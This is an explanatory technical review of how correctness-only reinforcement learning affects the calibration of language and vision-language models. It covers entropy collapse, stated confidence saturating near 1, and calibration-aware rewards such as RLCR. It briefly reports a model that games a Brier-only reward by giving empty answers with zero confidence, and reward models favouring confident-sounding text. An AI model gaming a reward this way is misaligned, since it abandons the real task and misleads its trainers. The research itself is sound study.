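Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, with GRPO on mathematics problems. They tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems, with eight samples per problem. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error (PCE) rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The paper's main results table shows that the PCE values of 0.312 and 0.362 come from token probabilities and are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. For stated confidence, PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363. On AIME24 alone, PCE by token probability rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

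These numbers are weaker evidence of growing overconfidence than they appear. On the same five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. PCE after training was higher than ECE, which is impossible under the published definition because PCE is only the overconfident part of ECE. Ma and colleagues may have averaged PCE over only the answers in overconfident bins. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so confidence did become somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

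The mean confidence is also hard to reconcile with the table. On AIME24, accuracy plus ECE after training is 0.425 + 0.370 = 0.795, and mean confidence cannot exceed that sum, yet the reported figure is above 0.98. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but for a solution of 1,000 tokens, a product of 0.88 would require a typical token probability of 0.9999. The curve probably shows the typical probability of a single token rising from 0.88 to 0.98. If so, the run shows that the model became more certain of each token it wrote, but not necessarily more overconfident about its answers.

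In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also text-only, with GRPO and compared the average log-probability per token in right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. After training, both had risen and the gap had narrowed. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) also reports that GRPO moved typical token probabilities close to 1 in both right and wrong responses.

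Jin and colleagues then found that adding a small reward for entropy reduced the overconfidence, while penalising entropy made it worse. They also found that accuracy could improve without a loss of entropy. In one run, they adjusted the entropy reward during training to hold entropy near its starting value of 0.37. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4%, compared with 44.1% to 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, however, it was 18.0%, compared with 19.0% to 21.1% for ordinary GRPO.

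They trace the loss of entropy to responses with positive advantages. Ignoring clipping, a sampled token with probability $\pi$ and advantage $A$ receives a push on its raw score of

$$A(1-\pi)$$

Every other token $v$ receives $-A\pi_v$. A positive advantage therefore raises the sampled token and lowers its alternatives. Since the model samples likely tokens most often, this tends to make them even more likely. Negative advantages have the opposite effect. Entropy fell to 0.015 when Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and rose to 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less.

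Clipping also affects entropy, but it is not the main cause of the fall. Entropy fell to about 0.02 under the default clipping limits and still fell to 0.07 without clipping. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 left entropy at 0.54, above where it started.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with GRPO

Yaldiz and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on tasks where the answer is a single token, such as an option letter or "Safe". They used text-only Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and measured confidence as the probability of that final token, which they call the decision token. They trained on only 500 examples per task. For commonsense reasoning, they trained on CommonsenseQA and also tested on OpenBookQA. For content moderation, they trained on OpenAI's moderation dataset and also tested on XSTest.

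The smallest model's results on CommonsenseQA, described earlier, were typical in that ECE fell much further after supervised fine-tuning than after GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than GRPO in all twelve comparisons across the three models and four datasets, while GRPO gave higher accuracy in eleven. GRPO always lowered ECE from the untrained model's level, but again mostly by raising accuracy.

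These results are consistent with the difference between expected reward and cross-entropy, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The supervised models learned to answer immediately, while the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first. So some of the difference in calibration could come from the reasoning rather than the training objective, and the authors' follow-up tests suggest that it does.

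In one of these tests, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from each model before training it themselves. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the decision token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. They conclude, correctly, that GRPO could not improve calibration because there were no calibrated responses to reinforce. Even if there had been, a correctness-only reward would not have singled them out, because it doesn't score the probability of the answer.

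They then tested where this certainty came from by replacing a model's reasoning on one question with reasoning from another question in the same dataset that led to a different answer. The model switched to the answer implied by the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and still gave it a probability close to 1. The decision token mostly copies the reasoning's conclusion, so its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely that answer is to be right.

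Training can change a model's answers without changing its measured confidence. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer in 60% of rollouts and to a wrong one in the rest, and always gives the final letter a probability of 0.99. If training raises the 60% to 90%, measured confidence stays at 0.99. The 60% and 90% are the model's chances of reaching the right answer over all the reasoning it might write. One can estimate these chances by sampling many responses, but not from the probability of the final letter in a single response.

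The decision token contributes little to the training update. Under Jin and colleagues' formula, a sampled token with a probability of 0.99 gets an update of only 0.01 times the advantage. When the model confidently copies a wrong conclusion, almost all of the correction goes to the less certain tokens in the reasoning.

Yaldiz and colleagues therefore train the decision token separately, with a cross-entropy loss, and apply the usual GRPO update to the rest of the response. The target for the decision token is a probability of 1 on the chosen option if the answer is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the smallest model's ECE from 24.4 to 16.0 points with no loss of accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 17.0 to 12.9, but accuracy also fell, from 81.8% to 79.2%.

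These targets leave some overconfidence even if training meets them perfectly. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and there are $K$ options, the average target for the chosen option is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

In a two-option task, an answer that is right 70% of the time would get a confidence of 0.85.

### Dividing by the standard deviation when outcomes are random

Dividing by the standard deviation also made models trained with GRPO overconfident about chance events in the text-only experiments of *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. This is a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true probabilities should have earned the highest average reward.

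Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the rollouts in a group predict 0.7 while the other half predict 0.9. If the event happens, the prediction of 0.9 earns 0.25 more than the prediction of 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.9 earns 1.10 less. On average, the overconfident prediction does worse:

$$0.7 \times 0.25 - 0.3 \times 1.10 \approx -0.15$$

GRPO compares rewards only within a group, and all the rollouts in a group face the same outcome. If half the rollouts get one reward and half get another, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, however far apart the rewards were. The prediction of 0.9 therefore gets +1 when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and −1 when it doesn't, for an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the larger penalty for being badly wrong, so GRPO reinforces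 the overconfident prediction.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO pushed the predictions to 0.01 for categories with a true probability below one half and to 0.99 for those above it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell.

| Training | ECE, simulated | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
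|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO compares each reward with the mean of the others in its group, and PPO uses a separate value model. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy was almost the same for all four methods, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec also calculated the advantages for a reward based on the Brier score and found a similar bias, but they didn't train a model with that reward.

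A correctness-only reward favours certainty even without the division. In the blurred-digit example, for a large group, the average push towards "8" is $0.4\,q(1-q)$ without the division and $0.4\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ with it. Both are positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1, so the model drifts towards "8" either way, though at different speeds.

### Evidence from models that take images

Few comparable measurements exist for vision-language models. Cui and colleagues write that calibration research has generally moved from output probabilities towards stated confidence and other estimates of uncertainty. They train and score stated confidence themselves, as do Xiao and colleagues. Dang and colleagues measured token-probability calibration in vision-language models, but did not compare models before and after correctness-only training.

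The closest evidence concerns entropy. In *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared two models built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. LMM-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, while VLM-R1 was trained on visual grounding, the task of drawing a box around the object that a text describes. Uncertain tokens became much rarer after the reasoning training, as in text-only models, but remained common after the grounding training, especially in box coordinates and object names.

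Li and colleagues attribute this to the reward. In many reasoning tasks only one final answer earns the reward, so training concentrates probability on it. In grounding, the reward is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, so hundreds of slightly different boxes can earn nearly the same amount. This fits the theory, although the two models also differ in their training data. High entropy doesn't imply good calibration here either, since a model can spread its probability over many similar boxes that all surround the wrong object.

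*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes rapid entropy collapse early in the reinforcement learning of a model that handles text, images and audio. It lists overfitting to easy questions as one cause. This is consistent with the extra weight GRPO puts on questions the model already gets right.

*The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed the token distributions of vision-language models very little, while supervised training on long reasoning changed them much more. It measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A small KL divergence is compatible with sharpening. If a token's probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98 and a single alternative has the remaining probability, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is only 0.07. None of these three papers reports calibration error, so the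 evidence that correctness-only training leaves token probabilities overconfident still comes almost entirely from text-only models.

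## Is the confidence a model states less reliable after training?

Stated confidence becomes less reliable in most of the experiments that measure it. After training that rewards only correct answers, models tend to state almost the highest possible confidence on every question, so their stated confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) often still falls, because accuracy rises.

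### A before-and-after test on text

The clearest test comes from Damani and colleagues. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model that had only been pre-trained, so no earlier reinforcement learning could affect the "before" figures. They trained one copy on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs of text, but two thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so a calibrated model would often have been unsure.

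| Trained on, tested on | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, HotpotQA | 0.397 → 0.630 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 0.533 → 0.539 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Big-Math, three mathematics datasets | 0.561 → 0.729 | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
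| Big-Math, five other datasets | 0.478 → 0.525 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 1.02 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 entirely because accuracy rose, and a rise in confidence offset part of the gain. Accuracy plus ECE, which is the upper limit on mean confidence, rose from 0.93 to 1.00. If mean confidence had stayed at 0.93 while accuracy rose to 0.63, ECE would have been about 0.30.

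The Brier score shows that the trained model's confidence was close to that limit. If a model always states a confidence of 1, its Brier score and ECE both equal its error rate. Here, the error rate, Brier score and ECE were all 0.37. Stating 0.95 every time would have given a Brier score of 0.34 and an ECE of 0.32.

On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so nothing masked the rise in confidence and ECE went from 0.40 to 0.46. The model trained on mathematics also had a higher ECE outside its own subject. (Its sum of 1.02 is slightly more than overconfidence alone can produce, so a little of that error must have another source.)

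Even before training on HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54. After training, the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. A system that routes doubtful answers to a person would have gained very little from the stated confidence of either model.

Two further results suggest that the trained model still had usable information about its errors. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.50 for its stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues prompted the trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, ECE on the six other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39 and the Brier score from 0.46 to 0.41. The base model had scored 0.40 and 0.41, so changing the prompt was enough to undo the loss of calibration on those datasets.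 On HotpotQA, the same prompt lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Other results on text

Other researchers have found the same split between familiar and unfamiliar questions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) compares three language models before and after correctness-only training on HotpotQA. On average, ECE improved by 5% on HotpotQA but worsened by 9% on three other datasets. However, AUROC rose by 5.5% on HotpotQA, where Damani and colleagues saw it fall.

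*RL-ARC* (2026), also on text, reports several results in which a model trained only on correctness appears to state full confidence every time. One has an accuracy of 0.39 and an ECE of 0.61, and another has an accuracy of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.40. In both, the Brier score equals the ECE and AUROC is 0.50. Tan and colleagues' mathematics runs, described earlier, ended similarly, with a mean confidence of 0.99.

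Ma and colleagues' mathematics run also fits, even though positive calibration error for stated confidence fell. Accuracy rose by more, so the sum of the two increased from 0.916 to 0.967. Mean confidence can't exceed that sum, and it may well have increased too.

In Fan and colleagues' runs, described earlier, stated confidence instead became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Saturation at the top of the scale is therefore common but not inevitable, even on text.

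### Qwen3-VL before and after training

Xiao and colleagues trained two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on 12,000 visual reasoning questions. They used several training methods, including the correctness-only reward, and tested the resulting models on thirteen benchmarks.

Xiao and colleagues show the correctness-only scores only in charts. Their tables compare the starting model with the strongest existing method, the Brier-based reward of Damani and colleagues. For the 4B model, that method raised average accuracy from 0.516 to 0.704 and lowered ECE from 0.421 to 0.167. Xiao and colleagues say it beat the other existing methods in both reasoning and calibration, so the correctness-only model must have ended with an ECE above 0.167.

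The ECE could therefore rise or fall from 0.421, but even a fall would be weak evidence that the model's stated confidence had become more reliable. A model with 70% accuracy that stated a confidence of 1 on every question would have an ECE of 0.30, well below the starting figure.

Xiao and colleagues started with the "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-VL, which the developer had already trained to follow instructions. A third model they tested, InternVL3.5-4B-MPO, had already been through preference training. Their "before" figures therefore come from models that had been trained further after pre-training, whereas Damani and colleagues began with a model that had only been pre-trained.

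### Starting figures that cannot all be right

The starting figures have a more serious problem. On Geo3K, the 4B model's ECE of 0.773 is too high for overconfidence alone to explain, given its accuracy of 0.514. Very low confidence in many right answers can't explain the excess either, because that would put the AUROC well below 0.5, and it is 0.504.

To see why, compare each confidence with its outcome. A right answer with confidence $c_R$ is off by $1-c_R$, and a wrong answer with confidence $c_W$ is off by $c_W$. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, these errors add up to

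$$(1-c_R)+c_W = 1-(c_R-c_W)$$

The total is at most 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, and at most 2 if it has the lower. The right answer has the higher confidence in a share $A$ of pairs, where $A$ is the AUROC, so the average total is at most $A+2(1-A)=2-A$. (Ties count as half and don't break the limit.)

ECE cannot exceed the average error over all answers, because averaging within a bin can only make errors cancel. No single error can exceed 1 either. The worst case therefore gives the more common kind of answer, right or wrong, an average error of 1, and the other kind an average error of $1-A$. With accuracy $a$, this means

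$$\mathrm{ECE} \le 1 - A\cdot\min(a,\,1-a)$$

For Geo3K, the limit is $1 - 0.504 \times 0.486 = 0.755$, but the reported ECE is 0.773, so no set of confidences can produce all three figures from the same responses. For the 8B model, the ECE of 0.734 is also just above its limit of 0.730.

The most likely explanation is that accuracy covers every response, while ECE and AUROC cover only those with a readable confidence. Results on DynaMath, another mathematics benchmark, support this. Mean confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE if all three describe the same responses, but Xiao and colleagues report a mean confidence of 0.926 for the 4B model on DynaMath, where its accuracy plus ECE is 0.909. Their DynaMath histogram contains 3,087 responses from the starting model and 3,665 from the same model after training with the Brier-based reward. If the missing 578 had no readable confidence, the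 starting model failed to give one about 16% of the time. For overconfidence alone to explain the ECE on Geo3K, the missing share there would have to be much larger, at least 37%, and nearly all of the missing responses would have to be correct. The table could also contain an error. Xiao and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy.

The starting figure for the 8B model is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues give its average ECE as 0.401 in their table but 0.204 in their text. The main table of Yang and colleagues does not resolve this discrepancy, because its figures for individual benchmarks match those of Xiao and colleagues to the third decimal, including the 0.773 on Geo3K. In a separate comparison with another model, over the same number of benchmarks, Yang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.275 and an AUROC of 0.664 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.402 and 0.561 in their main table.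 With a starting ECE anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40, it would be hard to tell whether correctness-only training had improved or worsened calibration.

### A clearer test on medical images

*Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma1.5-4B, a Google model with medical training, on questions about medical images before and after further training. Such models are already overconfident before any further training. The paper cites *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Park and colleagues, 2026), which studied three model families, including Qwen3-VL, as evidence that overconfidence persists across families and sizes.

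Xie and colleagues trained both models with GRPO on 4,919 questions from SLAKE, a dataset that includes questions about organs, abnormalities and types of scan. The models wrote their reasoning, then an answer, then their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The reward depended on the answer and the output format, but not on the stated confidence. The averages below are taken over three training runs per model. The six other datasets contain 4,584 questions, none of which were used in training.

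| Model and test | Accuracy before → after | AUROC before → after | Response to a changed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, SLAKE | 0.443 → 0.639 | 0.579 → 0.535 | 0.587 → 0.516 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, six other datasets | 0.450 → 0.494 | 0.696 → 0.507 | 0.782 → 0.529 |
| MedGemma1.5-4B, SLAKE | 0.478 → 0.677 | 0.615 → 0.506 | 0.535 → 0.503 |
| MedGemma1.5-4B, six other datasets | 0.494 → 0.586 | 0.590 → 0.502 | 0.502 → 0.504 |

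Accuracy rose in every case, and AUROC fell almost to chance. After training, Qwen3-VL-2B stated only two confidence values on the 1,061 SLAKE test questions, one at each end of the scale, and MedGemma stated only one. A single value gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the count for MedGemma probably comes from just one of the three runs. Most of the stated confidences were at the top of the scale. If MedGemma always stated 100, its ECE would be 0.32 on SLAKE and 0.41 on the other datasets.

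The last column shows whether confidence depends on the image. Xie and colleagues kept the question and swapped the image for another real one with a different correct answer. Among cases where the model was right about the first image and wrong about the second, the score is the share in which confidence fell, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence did not track the change. On the six other datasets, Qwen3-VL-2B's score fell from 0.782 to 0.529.

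This helps fill a gap in the corruption tests by Cui and colleagues, which had no figures from before correctness-only training. At least for Qwen3-VL-2B, confidence seems to have become less sensitive to the image during training. MedGemma's confidence was barely sensitive to the image even before training.

These falls may be partly due to how confidence was measured. Xie and colleagues used the number the model wrote for the trained models, but calculated confidence for the untrained ones from the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens. If a model always writes "90" but gives that number a slightly higher probability when its answer is right, the written number has an AUROC of 0.5, while the probabilities can give a higher one. The untrained models might therefore have scored closer to chance if they had been judged by their written numbers.

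The drop for Qwen3-VL-2B on SLAKE, from 0.579 to 0.535, is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.059 between training runs. The drop from 0.696 to 0.507 on the other datasets is much harder to dismiss as noise, but we would need to use the same measurement before and after training to know how much of it is real. The finding that stated confidence collapses to one or two numbers after training doesn't depend on this comparison.

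As in the text experiment by Damani and colleagues, the trained model's internal states still contained some information about whether its answers were right. A small classifier that used the trained Qwen3-VL-2B's internal states to predict correctness had an AUROC of 0.952 on SLAKE, but only 0.666 on the other datasets. The model's stated confidence no longer reflected this information.

### Studies of reasoning models

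Some evidence suggests that training models to reason makes their stated confidence more reliable. Damani and colleagues cite two studies of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that these models express their confidence better than other models do, and that slow thinking can improve their calibration. But Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models are still overconfident and can become more so as they reason more deeply. They also found that calibration can improve when a model examines its own reasoning, which is called introspection.

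These findings are consistent with a reward that does nothing to improve stated confidence. A model that has learned to write at length can use some of that text to consider what might be wrong, which can make the confidence it then states more accurate. Prompting Damani and colleagues' model to analyse its uncertainty had this effect. Deeper reasoning can also produce more arguments for an answer the model has already chosen, which would explain why it sometimes makes overconfidence worse.

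Comparing a finished reasoning model with an ordinary one also doesn't isolate the effect of the correctness-only reward on confidence, because the two may differ in supervised training data, response length and any preference training. The comparison is still useful for someone choosing a model.

### Training on human preferences does push confidence up

An older kind of reinforcement learning rewards high stated confidence directly. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of quality.

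With such a reward, the average push on the confidence tokens is no longer zero. Take the earlier example of a model that writes "0.9" with probability 0.8 and "0.3" with probability 0.2 after a given answer. If the reward model scores the same answer 0.1 higher when "0.9" follows it, the average push towards "0.9" is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.016$$

The push is the same for right and wrong answers, so it raises confidence in both. Under the correctness-only reward, the difference in score and the average push are both 0.

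Preference training could explain why an instruction-tuned model is overconfident before correctness-only training begins, but not the rise in overconfidence that Damani and colleagues saw. Their starting model had no preference training, and their reward came from a fixed rule.

### Why does confidence rise if the reward does not ask for it?

Tests on other datasets are evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model's confidence rises to match its improved accuracy. After training on HotpotQA, accuracy on those datasets rose by less than one percentage point, yet the limit on mean confidence rose from 0.93 to 1.00. In the text experiments on HotpotQA and mathematics, mean confidence was also far above accuracy before training, so a calibrated model would have lowered its confidence or kept it level until accuracy caught up.

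Random updates to the confidence tokens are another possible cause. These updates cancel on average, but not in every batch. Once chance has made one number very likely, the model rarely samples the others, so later updates become small and that number tends to stay likely. This could produce the one or two values that Xie and colleagues observed. It can't explain Damani and colleagues' result, because they asked for a confidence only at evaluation, so training had no confidence tokens to update.

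In their design, the request for a number may have been unfamiliar to the model, which could explain why its answer didn't reflect its uncertainty. But Tan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues included a confidence in every training response, and their models also ended up stating confidence near the top of the scale. GRPO's division by the standard deviation isn't necessary for this result either, since Tan and colleagues left it out.

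A more general sharpening of the model's probabilities would fit these results better. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only model, assign higher probabilities to its own responses, as it had with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, the gap between right and wrong responses became even narrower. If the same sharpening reaches the confidence tokens through the shared weights, a model that usually wrote a high number would come to write it almost every time, and a model that mostly wrote low numbers would settle on a low one. Jin and colleagues measured token probabilities rather than stated confidence, so this effect on stated confidence is untested.

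The model's stated confidence could also depend on the rest of its response. Training may teach it to write more assured reasoning, with fewer alternatives, which would naturally lead it to state higher confidence. Yang and colleagues tested how much the response affects confidence in vision-language models, although not in models trained only for correctness. They replaced one part of a response at a time and compared the probabilities of the possible confidence scores before and after. For Qwen3-VL-4B before further training, replacing the description of the image made almost no difference in about 40% of cases, and replacing the answer made almost none in 58% to 72%. Replacing the reasoning made almost none in only 18% to 23%, so reasoning had the most influence of the three.

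When they instead hid a growing share of the response from the model, its confidence fell slightly, then rose again once the whole response was hidden. A model that bases its confidence mainly on its reasoning should not become more confident when it can't see any of that reasoning. More assured text may therefore explain some of the rise in confidence after training, but probably not a confidence close to 1 on almost every question.

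A direct test would be to have the trained and untrained models rate each other's solutions. If the stated confidence depended on which model wrote the solution, the cause would be the solution's text. If it depended on which model did the rating, the cause would be a change in the weights that turn a finished answer into a confidence rating.

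## Which rewards make honest confidence the best policy?

A reward can correct a model's stated confidence only if it depends on that confidence. Not every reward of this kind makes honesty pay, though. Suppose the reward is minus the distance between the confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

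$$-p(1-c) - (1-p)c = -p + (2p-1)c$$

The expected reward is linear in $c$, so the best confidence is 1 whenever $p$ is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. A model that is right 60% of the time would therefore get the most reward by reporting a confidence of 1.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score, as a proper scoring rule, avoids this problem. It is also strictly proper, meaning that every report other than the true chance of being right does worse on average. Its expected penalty is

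$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is zero only when $c = p$. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also strictly proper. Its penalty is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. The two rules differ most on confident errors. For a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss, and the log penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 1.

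A proper scoring rule is not a sufficient reward by itself, because it rewards calibration but not correct answers. The term $p(1-p)$ is zero when $p$ is 1 and also when $p$ is 0, so a model that always answers wrongly and states zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took their model trained only on correctness and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

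### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues therefore keep the correctness reward and subtract the Brier penalty from it. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. With $y$ as the outcome, the reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$, which is between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns $-c^2$, which is between −1 and 0. The expected reward is

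$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Both halves of the theorem follow from the last expression. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest at $c = p$, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 70% chance of being right and another 40%, the highest expected reward is 0.49 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

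The chance $p$ is the share of right answers among cases that the model cannot distinguish with the information it has. It is defined over a group of cases because any single answer is either right or wrong.

The theorem identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it or show how strong the incentive is. Under a correctness-only reward, raising the chance of a right answer by 0.05 always adds 0.05 to the expected reward. Under RLCR with honest confidence, raising that chance from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.0925. RLCR therefore rewards progress less on hard questions and more on easy ones than a correctness-only reward does. Researchers disagree about whether RLCR lowers accuracy in practice.

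### The same eight answers under RLCR

The earlier group of eight rollouts had five right answers and three wrong ones. If the right answers all have a stated confidence of 0.90, the rewards have a mean of 0.393 and a standard deviation of 0.802.

| Rollout | Stated confidence | Correctness-only advantage | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five right answers | 0.90 | +0.77 | 0.99 | +0.74 |
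| Wrong answer | 0.95 | −1.29 | −0.90 | −1.62 |
| Wrong answer | 0.90 | −1.29 | −0.81 | −1.50 |
| Wrong answer | 0.30 | −1.29 | −0.09 | −0.60 |

The most confident error is now penalised nearly three times as strongly as the least confident one. These figures use the standard GRPO formula. Damani and colleagues omit the division by the standard deviation, which gives +0.60, −1.30, −1.20 and −0.48. They expect this to help with extreme miscalibration. Omitting it also avoids the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found, because the theorem is about expected reward and the division changes what training maximises.

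The average push on the confidence tokens is no longer zero either. Take the earlier model that writes "0.9" with probability 0.8 and "0.3" with probability 0.2. After a right answer, "0.9" earns 0.48 more than "0.3". After a wrong answer, it earns 0.72 less. If answers of this kind are right with probability $p$, the average push towards "0.9", before any division, is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times [0.48p - 0.72(1-p)] = 0.16\,(1.2p - 0.72)$$

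This is positive when $p$ is above 0.6 and negative when it is below. Because 0.6 is halfway between the two numbers, training favours whichever is closer to $p$.

The model can now learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. Suppose seven wrong answers are given with confidence 0.95 and one with 0.30. Their rewards are −0.90 and −0.09, so the advantages are −0.38 for each of the seven and +2.65 for the one. (Without dividing by the standard deviation, they are −0.10 and +0.71.) Training makes the whole cautious response more likely, including its wrong answer, because every token in a rollout shares the same advantage.

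This signal, however, requires the stated confidences to differ within a group. If all eight wrong answers state 0.95, all eight rewards are equal and the advantages are zero, just as under a correctness-only reward. RLCR will therefore provide little of this signal to a model that already writes the same number on almost every question. Larger groups are more likely to include different confidences, and Damani and colleagues sample 32 responses per question.

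### What RLCR achieves on text

The experiments in this section all use text, though later work has applied RLCR to images. Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B on the same HotpotQA questions as their correctness-only model. RLCR also asks the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing after answering and before stating its confidence. They tested each model with and without this analysis to separate its effect from that of the reward.

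| Training | Written analysis at test time | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE, six other datasets | Tokens per response, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | no | 0.630 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Correctness-only | yes | 0.623 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR | no | 0.617 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | yes | 0.621 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Without written analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA is 0.09, compared with 0.37 for the correctness-only model. Adding the analysis lowers ECE by another 0.06 and more than doubles the response length.

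The ablation has two possible confounds. The RLCR model wrote analyses throughout training and skipped them only at test time, so it may have kept some of their benefit. It had also practised stating a confidence, which the correctness-only model had not. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the result, because Tan and colleagues included a confidence in every training response and their correctness-only model still ended up at 0.99.

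RLCR's low ECE on HotpotQA mainly reflects lower confidence overall. A model with 62.1% accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 0.621 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, against 0.37 for the correctness-only model, so a well-chosen constant would have achieved more than four fifths of the improvement. The rest came from giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, close to the 0.72 that the correctness-only model's token probabilities had already reached.

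Confidence was less reliable on unfamiliar questions. On the six other datasets, the RLCR model's accuracy was 0.562, slightly above the correctness-only model's 0.539, and its AUROC was 0.68. But its ECE was 0.21, seven times as high as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets, so the model gave high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

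The gain also varies between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with correctness-only training. Qwen3-8B improved less, with an ECE of 0.23 under RLCR and 0.36 under correctness-only training, and its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.58 and 0.53). When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics, its ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with correctness-only training, at almost the same accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%).

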